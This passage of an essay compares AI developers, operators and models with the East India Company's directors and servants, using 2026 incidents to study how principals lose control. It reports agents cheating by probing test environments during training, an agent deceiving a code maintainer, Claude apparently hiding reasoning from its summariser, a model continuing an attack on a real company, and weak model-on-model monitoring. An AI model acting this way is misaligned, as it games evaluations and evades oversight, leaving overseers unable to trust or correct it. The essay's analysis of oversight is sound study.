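Writers who compare AI with the East India Company have different agents in mind. Dalrymple and the political scientist Allison Stanger, who drew the comparison in 2025 and 2026, mean the technology firms. In their version, the state, or the public it represents, is in danger of losing control. Marcuzzi and Terzi see the same relation when they compare the chartered companies with SpaceX. Miller compares the company with the AI systems themselves, and the societies that come to depend on those systems are the ones that lose control.

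A government's control over a firm is separate from the firm's control over its models, and we can learn little about one from evidence about the other. A firm could escape its government with the help of models that obeyed it perfectly. It could also follow every law and still lose control of its models, as OpenAI did for a few days without any sign that it was defying the state.

An AI developer is most like the Court of Directors, because it chooses its agents, writes their standing orders, profits from their work and can remove those that misbehave. Operators resemble the governors and councils abroad, who gave daily orders within limits set in London. Users have no good counterpart. They give orders as governors did, but they are also customers, and the company's customers did not command its soldiers.

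A developer that releases a model with few rules is more like the Crown, and will likewise record few breaches. AISI's tests show how this can happen, because the institute had not forbidden most of the behaviour that shocked it.

The state's position is closer to that of Parliament after 1773. The Regulating Act required the directors to give ministers copies of important letters from India within fourteen days. SB 53 gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state of California, or one day if lives are in immediate danger. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within two to fifteen days, which they consider too slow for an emergency. The state learns what has happened through such laws but gains no power to direct a model. AISI directed models, but as a user, with no power over their training.

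Members of the public are not a model's principals unless they are using it. The maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive could refuse the code but had no right to give the agent orders. Outsiders are like the people of Bengal in that respect, but unlike the Bengalis, many of them can vote for the governments that regulate the developers.

### Differences between servants and models

The company's servants disobeyed mainly to get rich. Models do not buy estates or lose an income when they are dismissed. Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal in any of its three incidents, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge. The models in these cases were more like Raffles, who sought a station his superior wanted, than like the private traders in Bengal.

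The difference is smaller in OpenAI's case. Developers train models by rewarding success. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced them. The agents sought a passing grade, which OpenAI had treated as a sign of good work. The directors had made a comparable mistake by keeping what their servants won without orders, but they knew what they were accepting, while OpenAI found out afterwards from its records.

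A company was also made of people, who could change their masters by buying votes in the General Court or seats in Parliament. Nothing in the 2026 incidents resembles this. But developers increasingly rely on models to monitor other models. OpenAI is spending more on automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning, and the Observatory had Claude score incidents that often involved Claude. The directors had a similar problem, because they judged their servants by letters the servants had written.

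The directors could not read their servants' thoughts. Napier admitted in his diary, where Ellenborough could not see it, that he had no right to seize Sind. Developers can read much of what a model writes while it reasons, and the best evidence against OpenAI's agents comes from that reasoning. It helps only if someone reads it in time and the model writes it honestly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found one screenshot, which they could not verify, that seems to show Claude hiding its reasoning from the model that summarises it for users.

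Orders now arrive instantly, which should help the principal, as the telegraph did in Anderson's data. Yet Anthropic discovered the Claude incidents on 24 July, and the earliest dated from April. That delay was about as long as the fastest exchange of letters with India in the 1840s. It came from a lack of attention, which is easier to fix than distance was. AISI's staff needed only an hour once an alarm had gone off.

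Developers can also retrain a model, rerun it under the same conditions to see what it does, or withdraw it everywhere at once, none of which a director could do to a servant. Parekh writes that by late September OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July, so it evidently considered such pauses acceptable. But copies of a model share its faults. The East India Company had one Clive, and the council in Calcutta sometimes disagreed with him. In all four runs where Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, it continued the attack.

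Copying can also put a model beyond its developer's control. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. The developer of such a model could not recall it or stop users from removing its rules. If the model then did harm on a user's orders, that user would have *kept control*. The developer would not have lost control, because it had already knowingly given up its authority by publishing the weights.
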